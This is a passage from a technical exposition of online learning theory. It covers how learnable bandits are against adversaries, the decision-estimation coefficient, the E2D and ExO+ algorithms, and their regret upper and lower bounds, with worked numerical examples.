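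In the single-spike class, a good arm has no good neighbours, and pulling other arms does not help locate it. The learner fails even in a fixed environment, so this class has no gap. In the half-interval class, good arms are plentiful in each function but can be rare in an average of two.

### Why a positive volume is enough

An adversary can play functions from F in any order, not only at random. For example, it could play one function for a thousand rounds and then another. If fₜ now denotes the function played in round t, the total reward of a fixed arm π is f₁(π) + … + f_T(π). This is T times the arm's reward under the average function f̄, which always lies in co(F). The best arm in hindsight is therefore the best arm of f̄, whatever the order of play.

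Against an oblivious adversary, Hanneke and Wang use this in a short algorithm. Write γ for γ(co(F), α).

1. Take a distribution p whose guaranteed chance of success on the hull is at least γ/2.
2. Draw m = (2/γ) ln T arms from p.
3. Run Exp3 on these m arms and ignore all others.

The adversary has already settled f̄, so each drawn arm is within α of the best with probability at least γ/2. All m draws miss with probability at most 1/T. Regret is therefore at most

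αT + 2√(mT ln m) + 1.

The first term comes from restricting play to the drawn arms, and the second is the regret of Exp3 among them. If γ is 0.1 at α = 0.01, then over 100 million rounds the learner draws 369 arms, and the bound is about 1.9 million, or less than 0.02 per round. If α shrinks slowly as T grows, the regret per round tends to zero.

In a fixed environment, the learner can pull each drawn arm on the order of 1/α² times, up to logarithmic factors, and keep the one with the best average, so it does not need Exp3.

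### Why it is necessary

To prove the converse, we use a learner with sublinear regret to construct a distribution p for the blind pull. We run the learner for n rounds, and in each round we set the reward to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, regardless of the arm pulled. We then choose one of the n pulls at random, and p is the distribution of its arm.

To see that p has a positive chance of success, suppose f̄ is any average function in co(F), and the learner plays against an adversary that draws a function in each round from a mixture whose average is f̄. With rewards of 0 or 1, arm π gives a reward of 1 with probability f̄(π). If n is large enough, regret is at most αn/4, so an arm chosen at random from those pulled is within α of the best with probability at least 1/2.

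A fair coin matches any given 0-or-1 reward half the time. With probability 2⁻ⁿ, all n coin tosses match the rewards in the real game, and the learner then pulls the same arms as in that game. So an arm drawn from p is near-best for f̄ with probability at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. Since n depends on the learner's regret guarantee and not on f̄, the same bound holds for every f̄ in the hull.

The adversary in this proof only mixes. It never reacts to the learner or varies its weights.

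### Adaptive adversaries

The algorithm above draws its arms once and then keeps them, which an adaptive adversary can exploit. Consider the class of all functions on [0, 1] that equal 1 except on a set of total length zero. A uniform draw is optimal with probability 1, so the volume is 1, and averaging doesn't change that. But an adaptive adversary can set the reward to 0 at every arm the learner has pulled. A learner restricted to m arms then earns at most m in total, while an arm it never drew earns T.

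A learner that draws a fresh arm every round avoids this problem. Hanneke and Wang therefore treat distributions as arms. They define an (α, β)-*distribution cover* of a class as a set of distributions such that, for every function in the class, the set contains a distribution from which a drawn arm is within α of the best with probability at least 1 − β. In the example above, the uniform distribution alone is a cover.

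Given a finite cover of co(F), the learner runs Exp3-IX, the variant with less variable regret, on the distributions. When the algorithm selects one, the learner draws a new arm from it. Some distribution in the cover suits the average function f̄ and loses at most α + β per round compared with the best arm. With k distributions, regret is at most

(α + β)T + 2√(2kT ln k).

It remains to prove, by contradiction, that a finite cover exists whenever the volume of the hull is positive at every scale. Let p be a distribution that finds a near-best arm of every function in the hull with probability at least δ. If no finite cover existed, one could build a long list of functions from the hull, each chosen so that knowing which arms are good for the earlier functions helps little in finding a good arm for the new one. So few arms would be good for almost all the functions on the list.

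On average over the list, p still puts weight δ on the near-best arms, so some arm is near-best for at least a fraction δ of the functions. The average of those functions is in the hull, so p must put weight at least δ on the arms that are near-best for the average. Because one arm is close to the maximum of every function being averaged, any other arm that is near-best for the average must also be good for almost all of them. The weight p puts on such arms shrinks exponentially with the length of the list and falls below δ when the list is long enough, which is a contradiction.

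The proof has to use averaging, as an example from Hanneke and Wang shows. In their class, a third of the arms have reward 1, a third have reward 1/2 and a third have reward 0. Pulling an arm uniformly at random succeeds with probability 1/3, yet the class has no finite cover for small α and β, and its convex hull has volume zero.

### From learnability to the number of rounds

The volume is a much weaker guide to how long learning takes. Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* that the theorem for fixed environments leaves an exponential gap between its lower and upper bounds. With substantial noise, the number of pulls needed to find a near-best arm is at least of order log(1/γ) and, for a fixed tolerance, at most about 1/γ, up to logarithmic factors.

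The single-spike class with N arms is near the upper end. Its volume is 1/N, and the learner has to try a constant fraction of the arms. An example near the lower end has 2²⁰ prize arms and 20 pointer arms. One prize arm gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The prize arms are numbered in binary, and pointer k has a mean of 1/2 if the k-th digit of the winning arm's number is 1, and a mean of 0 otherwise. A blind pull still has only about a one in a million chance of success, but a learner that pulls each pointer ten times can identify the winning arm after 200 pulls, with at most a 2% chance of error.

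An adversary can make the pointers useless. It picks a number s and tosses a fair coin each round to choose between s and the number with every digit of s flipped. Each pointer then has a mean of 1/4 whatever s is, so the learner has to search the prize arms, where only two out of a million ever give a reward. It loses at least 1/4 per round on average until it finds one. Both settings are learnable because the number of arms is finite, but the learner needs 200 pulls in the stochastic setting and on the order of a million in the adversarial one.

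The bound on distribution covers is looser still. If the volume at scale αβ/8 is Γ, Hanneke and Wang's proof gives a cover of at most exp(8 ln(2/Γ)/(βΓ)) distributions. When Γ and β are both 0.1, this bound is about 10^1041. They leave open how large a cover has to be and whether every possible growth rate of regret occurs for some class.

The number of pulls a learner needs also depends on the noise. The coin-toss proof works because a fair coin can stand in for a 0-or-1 reward with any mean between 0 and 1, but it could not stand in for an arm whose reward is always exactly 0.3728. Brukhim and colleagues construct a class with K ordinary arms and one informative arm, whose mean reward encodes which ordinary arm is best. The volume is 1/K. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the learner needs on the order of K^(2/3) pulls, up to logarithms, or about 10,000 when K is a million. If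 the noise is well below K^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for the same K, one pull of the informative arm is enough, fewer than the lower bound of log(1/γ) would allow.

A similar theorem may be impossible without noise. Hanneke and Yang (2023), in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, describe a class for which the standard axioms of set theory don't settle whether it is learnable. With the usual combinatorial measures, a finite set of arms and functions can prove that a class is complex. Brukhim and colleagues show that no measure of this kind characterises noise-free learnability. Their proof takes any class that is complex by such a measure and adds an arm whose reward reveals the best arm. The same finite set still proves that the class is complex, but a learner now needs only two pulls to find the best arm.

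## The decision-estimation coefficient: measuring difficulty in a fixed environment

The generalized maximin volume separates learnable classes from unlearnable ones, but it is a poor guide to how many rounds learning takes. For a fixed environment, Foster, Kakade and colleagues proposed a finer measure, the *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC). It is the smallest worst-case regret per round after subtracting a term for the information that a decision reveals. A class has a large DEC when the decisions that would expose a wrong guess about the environment also incur high regret.

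### Squared Hellinger distance

The DEC needs a measure of how much one observation helps to tell two models apart. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the squared Hellinger distance is

D²(P, Q) = Σₓ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

with an integral instead of the sum for continuous outcomes. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 2 when no outcome is possible under both.

For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, heads contributes (√0.6 − √0.5)² = 0.0046 to D² and tails contributes (√0.4 − √0.5)² = 0.0056, so D² is 0.0101. A single toss is therefore nearly useless for telling the coins apart. For n independent tosses, the squared distance grows to 2 − 2(1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is 0.80 after 100 tosses and 1.99 after 1,000. In general, telling two models apart takes on the order of 1/D² observations.

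For coins that are nearly fair, D² is close to the squared difference between the means, but it can be much larger when outcomes are less random. Coins with heads probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 have a D² of 0.0001, but for 0.99 and 1.00 it is 0.0100, because a single tail rules out the second coin. For rewards between 0 and 1, D² is never smaller than the squared difference between the means. In reinforcement learning the observation is a whole trajectory, so D² also reflects differences between two models' transitions that don't affect the reward.

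### The coefficient as a game

Let M̄ be a *reference model*, which is the learner's current guess about the environment, and let π_M be the best decision under model M. For a number γ > 0, the DEC is

dec_γ(ℳ, M̄) = min over p, max over M in ℳ, of the average over π drawn from p of [ f(M, π_M) − f(M, π) − γ · D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ].

This is the value of a game with one round:

1. The learner, who knows M̄, picks a distribution p over decisions.
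2. An opponent who knows p picks the true model M from the class.
3. The learner pays its expected regret under M, minus γ times the information that its decision gives about the difference between M and M̄.

The opponent in this game only represents the worst case. In the actual learning problem, one unknown model generates every round. The parameter γ sets the weight of information relative to reward. The DEC of the whole class, dec_γ(ℳ), is the game's value for the worst reference model in ℳ. It falls as γ grows, and how fast it falls determines how regret grows with T.

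The class with only models A and B from the first section is small enough to solve by hand. Arm 1 always pays 1/2, and arm 2 pays 1 with probability 3/4 under A and 1/4 under B. Suppose the reference model is B, and the learner pulls arm 2 with probability r. If B is true, the learner pays r/4 and gains no information. If A is true, its regret is (1 − r)/4, but each pull of arm 2 gives information of D² = 2 − √3, or 0.268, while arm 1 gives none. The best r makes the two payments equal:

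r/4 = (1 − r)/4 − 0.268γr, so r = 0.25/(0.5 + 0.268γ).

At γ = 10 the learner pulls arm 2 in 7.9% of rounds and the value of the game is 0.020. At γ = 100 it pulls arm 2 in 0.9% of rounds and the value is 0.0023. If A is the reference model instead, the value is zero for every γ of at least 1, because arm 2 is both the best arm under A and the informative one.

### Inverse-gap weighting

For a bandit with N arms and no structure, a simple rule keeps the DEC at or below N/γ. Let g(π) be the amount by which arm π falls short of the best arm under the reference model. The learner plays arm π with probability

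p(π) = 1 / (λ + 2γ g(π)),

where λ is the number between 1 and N that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) credits this rule, *inverse-gap weighting*, to Abe and Long (1999).

Suppose three arms give rewards of 0 or 1, with means of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 under the reference model, and γ is 50. The gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.3, so λ must satisfy 1/λ + 1/(λ + 10) + 1/(λ + 30) = 1. This gives λ = 1.139 and probabilities of 87.8%, 9.0% and 3.2%. The table compares the learner's loss in the game under this rule and two simpler ones, for three possible true models. A negative number means the value of the information exceeds the regret.

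| True means | Always arm 1 | Each arm with probability 1/3 | Inverse-gap weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 (guess correct) | 0 | 0.133 | 0.019 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.100 | −0.536 | −0.089 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.200 | −4.365 | −0.234 |

A learner that always pulls arm 1 loses 0.2 in the last row however large γ is, because it never learns about arm 3. Uniform play is very informative but wasteful when the guess is correct. Inverse-gap weighting loses little in all three cases, well below the bound of N/γ = 0.06.

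To prove the bound for every possible truth M, let e(π) be the amount by which the true mean of arm π exceeds its mean under M̄. The expected regret then splits into three parts:

Σ p(π)g(π) + [e(π_M) − g(π_M)] − Σ p(π)e(π).

The proof bounds each part, using the fact that x ≤ cx²/2 + 1/(2c) for any c > 0.

1. The first part is the price of exploring when the guess is correct. Each term g/(λ + 2γg) is below 1/(2γ), and the apparent best arm contributes nothing, so the sum is at most (N − 1)/(2γ).
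2. For the second part, take c = γp(π_M). Then e(π_M) is at most (γ/2)p(π_M)e(π_M)² + 1/(2γp(π_M)). By the formula for p, the last term equals λ/(2γ) + g(π_M). The gap cancels, leaving at most N/(2γ) and the term in e².
3. For the third part, take c = γ. It is at most (γ/2)Σ p(π)e(π)² + 1/(2γ).

Together these give N/γ + γ Σ p(π)e(π)². Since e(π)² ≤ D², the second term is at most γ times the expected information, so subtracting γ times the expected information leaves at most N/γ.

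The cancellation in the second step explains the form of the weights. The learner rarely pulls an arm that looks bad, so it is slow to notice an error in its estimate of that arm. But such an arm can be the best one only if the error is large, which makes the error easier to notice.

Observing more makes the DEC smaller. Under full feedback, the learner can play the apparent best arm. Its regret is at most twice the largest error in any arm's mean, and therefore at most 2D. Since 2D ≤ γD² + 1/γ, the DEC is at most 1/γ for any number of arms.

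### From estimates to decisions

Foster, Kakade and colleagues turn the game into a learning algorithm, *estimation-to-decisions* (E2D). In each round t it does the following:

1. Form an estimate M̂ₜ of the true model from all past decisions, rewards and observations.
2. Solve the game with M̂ₜ as the reference model, which gives a distribution pₜ.
3. Draw a decision from pₜ, and add the resulting reward and observation to the data.

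Any method of estimation can be used in the first step. The guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of the DEC. Let M* be the true model and let Est be the total estimation error, that is, the sum over rounds of the expected D²(M*(πₜ), M̂ₜ(πₜ)). Subtracting and adding γ times this error gives

Reg(T) = Σₜ [expected regret in round t − γ · expected error in round t] + γ · Est.

Each bracket is the learner's payment in the game when the opponent picks M*. Since pₜ is the learner's best choice against the worst model, and M* is only one of the opponent's options, the bracket is at most dec_γ(ℳ, M̂ₜ). Therefore

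Reg(T) ≤ T · maxₜ dec_γ(ℳ, M̂ₜ) + γ · Est.

For a finite class of |ℳ| models, exponential weights keep the expected value of Est at or below ln|ℳ|. The method is Hedge with models in place of decisions. After each round, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability (or density) of what happened under that model. The estimate M̂ₜ is the weighted average of the models. Its total log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the observations, exceeds the true model's by at most ln|ℳ|, because the true model starts with 1/|ℳ| of the total weight. The expected excess in each round is at least D², so the expected sum of the squared distances is also at most ln|ℳ|.

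This limit doesn't depend on T. With a thousand models, the expected total error is at most 6.9, however many rounds the learner plays. The bound counts only errors at decisions the learner makes, so the estimate may remain badly wrong about the others.

If the DEC is at most C/γ, the regret bound is CT/γ + γ ln|ℳ|. A small γ makes the first term large, and a large γ makes the second term large. The best choice is γ = √(CT/ln|ℳ|), which gives

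Reg(T) ≤ 2√(C · T · ln|ℳ|).

With three arms, a thousand candidate models and 10,000 rounds, γ is 66 and the bound is 910. Exp3's guarantee for three arms is 257, so E2D has no advantage in this example. E2D is useful because the same argument works for any model class, with C reflecting the structure.

The class of all N-armed bandits is infinite, but the learner needs to estimate only N means. If it measures error by squared differences in means, a standard regression method keeps the total expected error at about N log T. Combining this method with inverse-gap weighting gives regret of order N√(T log T), which is worse than the optimal √(NT) by about a factor of √N. Foster, Kakade and colleagues mention that a more careful analysis would reduce the bound to √(NT log N).

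E2D generalises SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin introduced in *Beyond UCB* (2020) for *contextual bandits*. In these problems, the learner sees some information, such as a patient's medical record, before each choice. SquareCB predicts each arm's reward by regression and converts the predictions into probabilities by inverse-gap weighting. Foster and Rakhlin set γ = √(TN/Est), where Est is the regression's total squared error, and obtain regret of order √(NT · Est). *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) applies the same two steps to problems where decisions must also satisfy constraints.

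### Why the coefficient is polynomial for tabular MDPs

If each policy were treated as a separate arm, inverse-gap weighting would give a bound of 2^100/γ on the DEC for an MDP with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps. Foster, Kakade and colleagues prove that the DEC is at most 95H³SA/γ for tabular MDPs with total reward between 0 and 1. The bound can be this much smaller because an observed trajectory gives information about every policy that passes through the same states and actions. If the learner saw only the total reward of each episode, it would need exponentially many episodes in H, as with random play on the combination lock.

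The proof starts by bounding the reference model's error in a policy's value. This error is at most the sum, over all triples (h, s, a) of a step, a state and an action, of the probability that the policy reaches the triple under M̄ times the distance between the two models' rewards and transitions there. An opponent can therefore make a policy much better than the learner expects only by changing some triples that the policy reaches. There are HSA triples, or 200 in the example, and the learner has to keep checking those rather than all 2^100 policies.

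To do this, the learner picks one policy for each triple, namely the policy that maximises

(probability of reaching the triple under M̄) / (2HSA + η · gap of the policy under M̄),

where η = γ/(21H²). The ratio favours policies that reach the triple often without sacrificing much reward. The learner then applies inverse-gap weighting, with η in place of 2γ, to these policies and the apparent best one. In the example it randomises over at most 201 policies, which it can find by linear programming. The rest of the proof has the same three parts as for bandits, including the cancellation of the gap. The additional factors of H arise partly because errors accumulate over the steps of an episode, and partly because the learner observes trajectories from the true model but computes visiting probabilities under the estimated one.

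Another proof reverses the order of play. The opponent first commits to a distribution over models, and the learner then uses *posterior sampling*: it draws a model from that distribution and plays the best policy for that model. This gives a smaller bound of 26H²SA/γ. Under mild conditions the order of play doesn't change the value of the game, but this proof doesn't provide a strategy for a learner that has to move first.

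The transitions and rewards of a tabular MDP can be estimated with a total error of about HS²A, up to logarithms. This gives E2D regret of order √(H⁴S³A²T), while the optimal order is √(HSAT). In the example, ignoring constants and logarithms, average regret falls below 0.1 after about 4 billion episodes at this rate and after 20,000 at the optimal rate. E2D's regret is still polynomial in S, A and H.

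### Lower bounds and hard families

The DEC also limits what any algorithm can achieve. Up to constants and logarithms, Foster, Kakade and colleagues show that every algorithm has regret of at least

max over γ of min(dec_γ · T, γ)

on some model in the class, where γ is at least of order √T and the DEC is computed on a restricted class described below. If the DEC is C/γ, the two terms are equal at γ = √(CT), so regret is at least of order √(CT). The argument takes an arbitrary algorithm and finds a model on which it does badly:

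1. Run the algorithm with the reference model M̄ as the true environment, and let p be the average distribution of its decisions over the T rounds.
2. Since p is one of the learner's options in the game, some model M makes the payment at least dec_γ. The expected regret of p under M is therefore at least dec_γ plus γ times the expected information.
3. Now run the algorithm with M as the true environment. If its decisions reveal little about the difference between M and M̄, it behaves much as before and loses about dec_γ per round. If they reveal more, its behaviour may improve, but the regret in step 2 was also higher, by γ for each unit of information, and this makes up for the improvement.

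The comparison in step 3 works only while total regret is below about γ, so the bound takes the smaller of the two terms. The comparison also requires a restriction called *localisation*: the best decision under M may be better than the best decision under M̄ by at most about γ/T. The class of models A and B shows why a restriction is needed. Trying each arm 50 times and then committing had regret of at most about 17 over 10,000 rounds, but without localisation the DEC of the class with B as the reference model is about 0.23/γ, which would correspond to regret of order √T. The best arm has mean reward 3/4 under A and 1/2 under B, so localisation removes A from the comparison and the DEC drops to zero.

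To find the DEC's size from below, one can look for a *hard family*, a set of K models in which each is costly to miss and few decisions reveal it. Let M₁, …, M_K be models in the class and M̄ a reference model. Suppose there are numbers uᵢ(π) and vᵢ(π) between 0 and 1 such that, for every decision π,

- its regret under Mᵢ is at least α(1 − uᵢ(π)), and the uᵢ(π) add up to at most K/2 over the family;
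- its information about Mᵢ, D²(Mᵢ(π), M̄(π)), is at most βvᵢ(π) + δ, and the vᵢ(π) add up to at most 1.

Roughly, a decision can be good for at most half the models and informative about at most one of them. The hard-family lemma of Foster, Kakade and colleagues then gives

dec_γ ≥ α/2 − γ(β/K + δ).

To prove it, let the opponent draw one of the K models uniformly at random. Whatever the learner does, its average regret is at least α/2 and its average information is at most β/K + δ.

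For bandits, the reference model gives every arm a mean of 1/2, and Mᵢ raises the mean of arm i to 1/2 + Δ. Under Mᵢ, pulling any other arm incurs regret Δ. Only pulling arm i distinguishes Mᵢ from the reference model, with D² at most 3Δ². The lemma therefore applies with K = N, α = Δ, β = 3Δ² and δ = 0. It gives a lower bound of Δ/2 − 3γΔ²/N, which equals N/(48γ) when Δ = N/(12γ), so the upper bound of N/γ is correct up to a factor of 48. With γ of order √(NT), Δ is of order √(N/T), which is the hardest margin from earlier, and regret is of order √(NT).

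In the hard family for tabular MDPs, the learner walks down a binary tree to one of S/2 leaves, waits there for as many steps as it chooses and then takes one of A − 1 actions. The episode then ends, and the reward is 1 with probability 1/2. In each model of the family, one combination of leaf, step and action raises this probability to 1/2 + Δ. With 16 states, 3 actions and 10 steps there are 112 combinations, and the learner can test only one per episode. The number of combinations is of order HSA when episodes are long enough to leave sufficient steps after the learner reaches a leaf. The DEC is then at least of order HSA/γ, and regret is at least of order √(HSAT), which matches the regret of the best algorithms.

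The lemma also covers problems without noise, where regret doesn't grow like √T. Suppose one of 1,000 arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0, while in the reference model every arm gives 0. Then α is 1, β is 2, and the DEC is at least 1/2 − γ/500. This is above 1/4 for all γ below 125, so regret is on the order of the number of arms once the learner has had time to try them all. It then stops growing, because a single pull of the rewarding arm is enough to identify it.

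The table gives the DEC for several classes, up to constants and logarithms. The lower bounds on regret come from the DEC.

| Class | DEC | Lower bound on regret | Best possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| N arms | N/γ | √(NT) | √(NT) |
| Rewards linear in d features | d/γ | √(dT) | d√T |
| Lipschitz rewards on [0, 1] | 1/√γ | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Tabular MDPs | between HSA/γ and H²SA/γ | √(HSAT) | √(HSAT) |
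| Reward 0 except near a hidden direction in d dimensions | smaller of 1 and exp(d/8)/γ | exponential in d, or of order T | exponential in d, or of order T |

The last class is a smooth version of the single spike. Its reward is max(0, ⟨θ, π⟩ − b), where θ is the hidden direction and b is known. In high dimensions, exponentially many directions are far enough apart that testing one gives no information about the others.

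For linear rewards, the lower bound is too small by a factor of √d. The upper bounds include a term for estimating the model, which is ln|ℳ| for a finite class, but the lower bounds do not. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) describes this gap as still largely unsolved.

Foster, Kakade and colleagues show that the DEC does determine whether regret of order T^p is possible for some p < 1, provided that the class is convex and its estimation error grows more slowly than T^q for some q < 1. Such regret is possible if the DEC falls at least as fast as some positive power of 1/γ, and impossible if it falls more slowly than every such power.

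### The constrained version

Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, replaced the discount for information with a hard limit. Their constrained DEC is

dec^c_ε(ℳ, M̄) = min over p, max over M in ℳ with expected D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ≤ ε², of the expected regret under M.

The opponent may now choose only models that the learner's decisions would barely distinguish from the reference model. The natural value of ε is about 1/√T, because the total information over T rounds is then about 1, roughly the point at which the learner can begin to tell the models apart. Up to logarithms and additional terms of order √T, Foster, Golowich and Han prove that

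- every algorithm has expected regret of at least T · dec^c_ε on some model in the class, with ε of order √(1/T);
- under a mild condition on how fast the coefficient shrinks, some algorithm has regret of at most T · dec^c_ε, with ε of order √(Est/T).

For N arms the constrained DEC is of order ε√N, so the lower bound is again of order √(NT).

The new lower bound improves on the old one in three ways. It holds for expected regret, whereas the main 2021 bound holds only with a certain, possibly small, probability. It doesn't need localisation, because the limit on information has a similar effect. It also allows the reference model to lie outside the class, anywhere in its convex hull. The upper bound for E2D already used such reference models, since a weighted average of models is generally not in the class, but the 2021 lower bound did not. For some classes, this had left an arbitrarily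 large gap between the upper and lower bounds.

When the reference model is outside the class, the definition adds it to the models the opponent can choose. Otherwise the learner could explore so heavily that no model in ℳ satisfied the limit on information, and the value would be zero no matter how much reward the exploration gave up.

The two-model example shows how much the original and constrained DECs can differ. With B as the reference model, the learner can rule out A by pulling arm 2 with probability just above ε²/0.268. The resulting regret is 0.93ε² if B is true. The constrained DEC is also at most the smallest value of dec_γ + γε² over all γ, where dec_γ is the original DEC. At ε = 0.01, which corresponds to T = 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.0095, while the constrained DEC with reference model B is 0.000093. Multiplied by T, these are 95 and 0.93. Regret does stay bounded in this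 class, as the smaller number suggests, but the general theorems can't establish this because of their additional √T terms.

A hard limit makes the algorithm more complicated. The estimator controls only the total error, so in some rounds the estimate may be far enough from the truth that the true model violates the limit. Solving the game then gives no guarantee about regret in that round. The original DEC avoids this problem because the term γ · Est accounts for the error. Foster, Golowich and Han instead divide the rounds into epochs of doubling length. The true model satisfies the limit in at least half of an epoch's exploration rounds, so a small random sample of them almost certainly includes one of those. The learner spends the rest of the epoch collecting fresh data to identify such a round, then keeps only models close to the estimate it obtains. In the next epoch, it draws its estimates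 from the hull of those models. This controls regret even in rounds where the true model violates the limit.

The proof of the lower bound can allow reference models outside the class because, under mild conditions, if some algorithm has regret of at most R on ℳ, then another has regret of order R log T after any one model is added to ℳ. This holds for adding a single mixture even when adding all of them makes the class unlearnable, as in the half-interval example. The constrained DEC considers mixtures only as reference models, one at a time, so the opponent can choose only that reference model or a model in ℳ. In the adversarial setting, the opponent must be able to choose any model in the convex hull of ℳ.

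## The convex hull and the price of adversarial outcomes

An adversary that mixes models from ℳ can simulate any model in the convex hull co(ℳ), so regret against it is at least as large as in the hardest fixed environment in co(ℳ). Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues prove a near converse. Up to logarithmic factors and under some technical conditions, regret against any adversary depends on the *convexified DEC*, dec_γ(co(ℳ)), just as regret in a fixed environment depends on dec_γ(ℳ). The *price of adversarial outcomes*, the increase in regret when an adversary replaces the fixed model, therefore depends on how much larger dec_γ(co(ℳ)) is than dec_γ(ℳ).

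### Which player needs the hull

In the game that defines the convexified DEC, both the reference model and the opponent's model may be mixtures. In the half-interval class, where each reward function equals 1 on half of [0, 1] and 0 elsewhere, allowing mixtures for the opponent's model makes the game harder, but allowing them for the reference model does not.

- **Both models in the class.** The learner pulls an arm that has reward 1 under the reference model. If the true reward there is also 1, it has no regret. If the true reward is 0, its regret is 1, but the observation refutes the guess and D² is 2, so the learner pays 1 − 2γ. The DEC is therefore 0 for every γ of at least 1/2.
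- **Only the reference model in the hull.** Some arm has a mean of at least 1/2 under any such reference, and the learner pulls that arm. If the true reward is 0, the regret is 1 and D² is at least 2 − √2, or 0.586. The value of the game is then at most 0 for every γ of at least 1.71.
- **Both models in the hull.** Let the reference model give every arm a mean of 1/2. Whatever distribution p the learner picks, some arm s has probability zero under p. The opponent chooses the mixture with mean 1 at s and 1/2 elsewhere. The learner's regret is 1/2 and it gains no information, so it pays 1/2 for every γ. Pulling a uniformly random arm guarantees that it never pays more.

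Mixing does harm here when the truth is a mixture, because the truth can then match the guess at every arm the learner is likely to pull. If only the guess is a mixture, there is no harm, because any single function in the class is very different from a mixture.

### An algorithm that does not estimate the model

E2D, the algorithm for fixed environments, keeps its total estimation error below ln|ℳ| only because every observation comes from the same model. An adversary may play each model just once, and a single trajectory reveals only a few of an MDP's transition probabilities. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues therefore find the upper bound more surprising than the lower one, because it covers adversaries that change models arbitrarily, whereas the lower bound needs only an adversary that repeatedly samples from one mixture of models.

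Their algorithm, ExO⁺, estimates the rewards of decisions and never the model. It builds on *exploration by optimisation*, a method that Lattimore and Szepesvári introduced in 2020 and Lattimore and György extended in 2021. Write z for the reward and observation together. In each round t, the algorithm does the following:

1. Give each decision π a weight qₜ(π) proportional to exp(η · (f̂₁(π) + … + f̂ₜ₋₁(π))), where f̂ᵢ(π) is the estimate of its reward in round i.
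2. Choose a sampling distribution pₜ and an estimation function gₜ by solving an optimisation problem.
3. Draw a decision πₜ from pₜ and observe zₜ.
4. For every decision π, set f̂ₜ(π) = gₜ(π; πₜ, zₜ) / pₜ(πₜ).

Without step 2, ExO⁺ is essentially Exp3. Exp3 samples directly from the weights, so p = q, and it credits the observed reward only to the arm it pulled. In ExO⁺, g(π′; π, z) is the credit that decision π′ receives after the learner plays π and observes z, and it can be nonzero for many decisions at once. In a linear bandit, for example, one reward is evidence about every arm that points in a similar direction.

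Step 2 looks for the p and g that minimise the largest value, over all models M in ℳ and all decisions π* in Π, of

Γ = average of [f(M, π*) − f(M, π)] + (1/η) · average of [exp(η(f̂(π′) − f̂(π*))) − 1].

Here π is drawn from p, z from M(π) and π′ from the weights q. The first term is the learner's regret in this round if the adversary plays M and π* is the best decision. The second term is positive if the estimates favour decisions that already have weight, and negative if they favour π*. So the learner can accept some regret in a round if its estimates then move weight towards π*. It doesn't know M or π*, so it needs a p and g that work for every pair (M, π*).

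Under full feedback, the learner can take p = q and use the true rewards as estimates. Since eˣ ≤ 1 + x + x² for x ≤ 1, Γ is then at most η when η ≤ 1. This gives the same √(T ln|Π|) rate as Hedge.

Under bandit feedback, the exponential in Γ heavily penalises Exp3's occasional huge estimates. Suppose η is 0.01 and the learner pulls an arm with probability 0.001 that always gives a reward of 1. The estimate is 1,000, and exp(0.01 × 1,000) is about 22,000. If another arm is π*, this arm adds 0.001 × 0.001 × 22,000 / 0.01 = 2.2 to Γ, although no learner can lose more than 1 in a round. The optimisation can avoid this by sampling rare decisions more often than their weights suggest, or by accepting some bias in the estimates.

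ExO⁺ is mainly a theoretical device. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues note that its running time and memory grow linearly with the number of decisions, and the MDP with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps has 2^100 of them.

### The upper bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of ExO⁺ satisfies

Reg(T) ≤ dec_{1/(8η)}(co(ℳ)) · T + (2/η) · ln(|Π|/δ)

against every adversary, including adaptive ones. The proof has five steps.

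1. Fix a decision π*. As in the analysis of Hedge, the total weight starts at |Π| and ends no lower than the final weight of π*. If Xₜ denotes (1/η) ln[average over qₜ of exp(ηf̂ₜ(π′))] − f̂ₜ(π*), this implies that the sum of the Xₜ is at least −(ln|Π|)/η.
2. The regret against π* is therefore at most (ln|Π|)/η plus the sum, over all rounds, of the regret in round t and Xₜ.
3. By a standard tail inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ the sum of the Xₜ is at most the sum of (1/η) ln E[exp(ηXₜ)], plus ln(|Π|/δ)/η. This holds for all π* at once, so it doesn't matter if the best decision depends on chance events during play.
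4. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, the regret in round t plus (1/η) ln E[exp(ηXₜ)] is at most Γ, evaluated at π* and the model Mₜ that the adversary actually played. The learner chose pₜ and gₜ to make the largest possible Γ as small as it could. Write exo_η(ℳ) for that minimised value under the worst weights q. Every round then contributes at most exo_η(ℳ).
5. Finally, exo_η(ℳ) ≤ dec_{1/(8η)}(co(ℳ)).

The first four steps require only that each Mₜ belong to the class, because the learner has prepared for every model in it. The models of different rounds don't have to be related.

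The convex hull enters only in step 5. Γ is linear in the model, so its value for a mixture is the average of its values for the components, and an opponent gains nothing by choosing from co(ℳ) instead of ℳ. Mixing can help the opponent in the DEC, because a mixture can be closer to the reference model than any of its components. In the half-interval example, each component differs from a fair coin at every arm, but the mixture differs from it only at s. A quantity that is the same for ℳ and co(ℳ) can therefore match the DEC of co(ℳ), but not in general the DEC of ℳ.

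To prove step 5, Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues reverse the order of play. The opponent first announces a joint distribution over M and π*. After playing π and observing z, the learner can use Bayes' rule to compute how likely each decision is to be π*. With the best choice of g, the second term of Γ is at most −D²/(2η), where D² is the distance between this posterior and the weights q. Γ then has the same form as the DEC, which is regret minus a multiple of information. The corresponding update in step 1 of the algorithm makes the new weights proportional to √(q · posterior), which is halfway between q and the posterior on a logarithmic scale.

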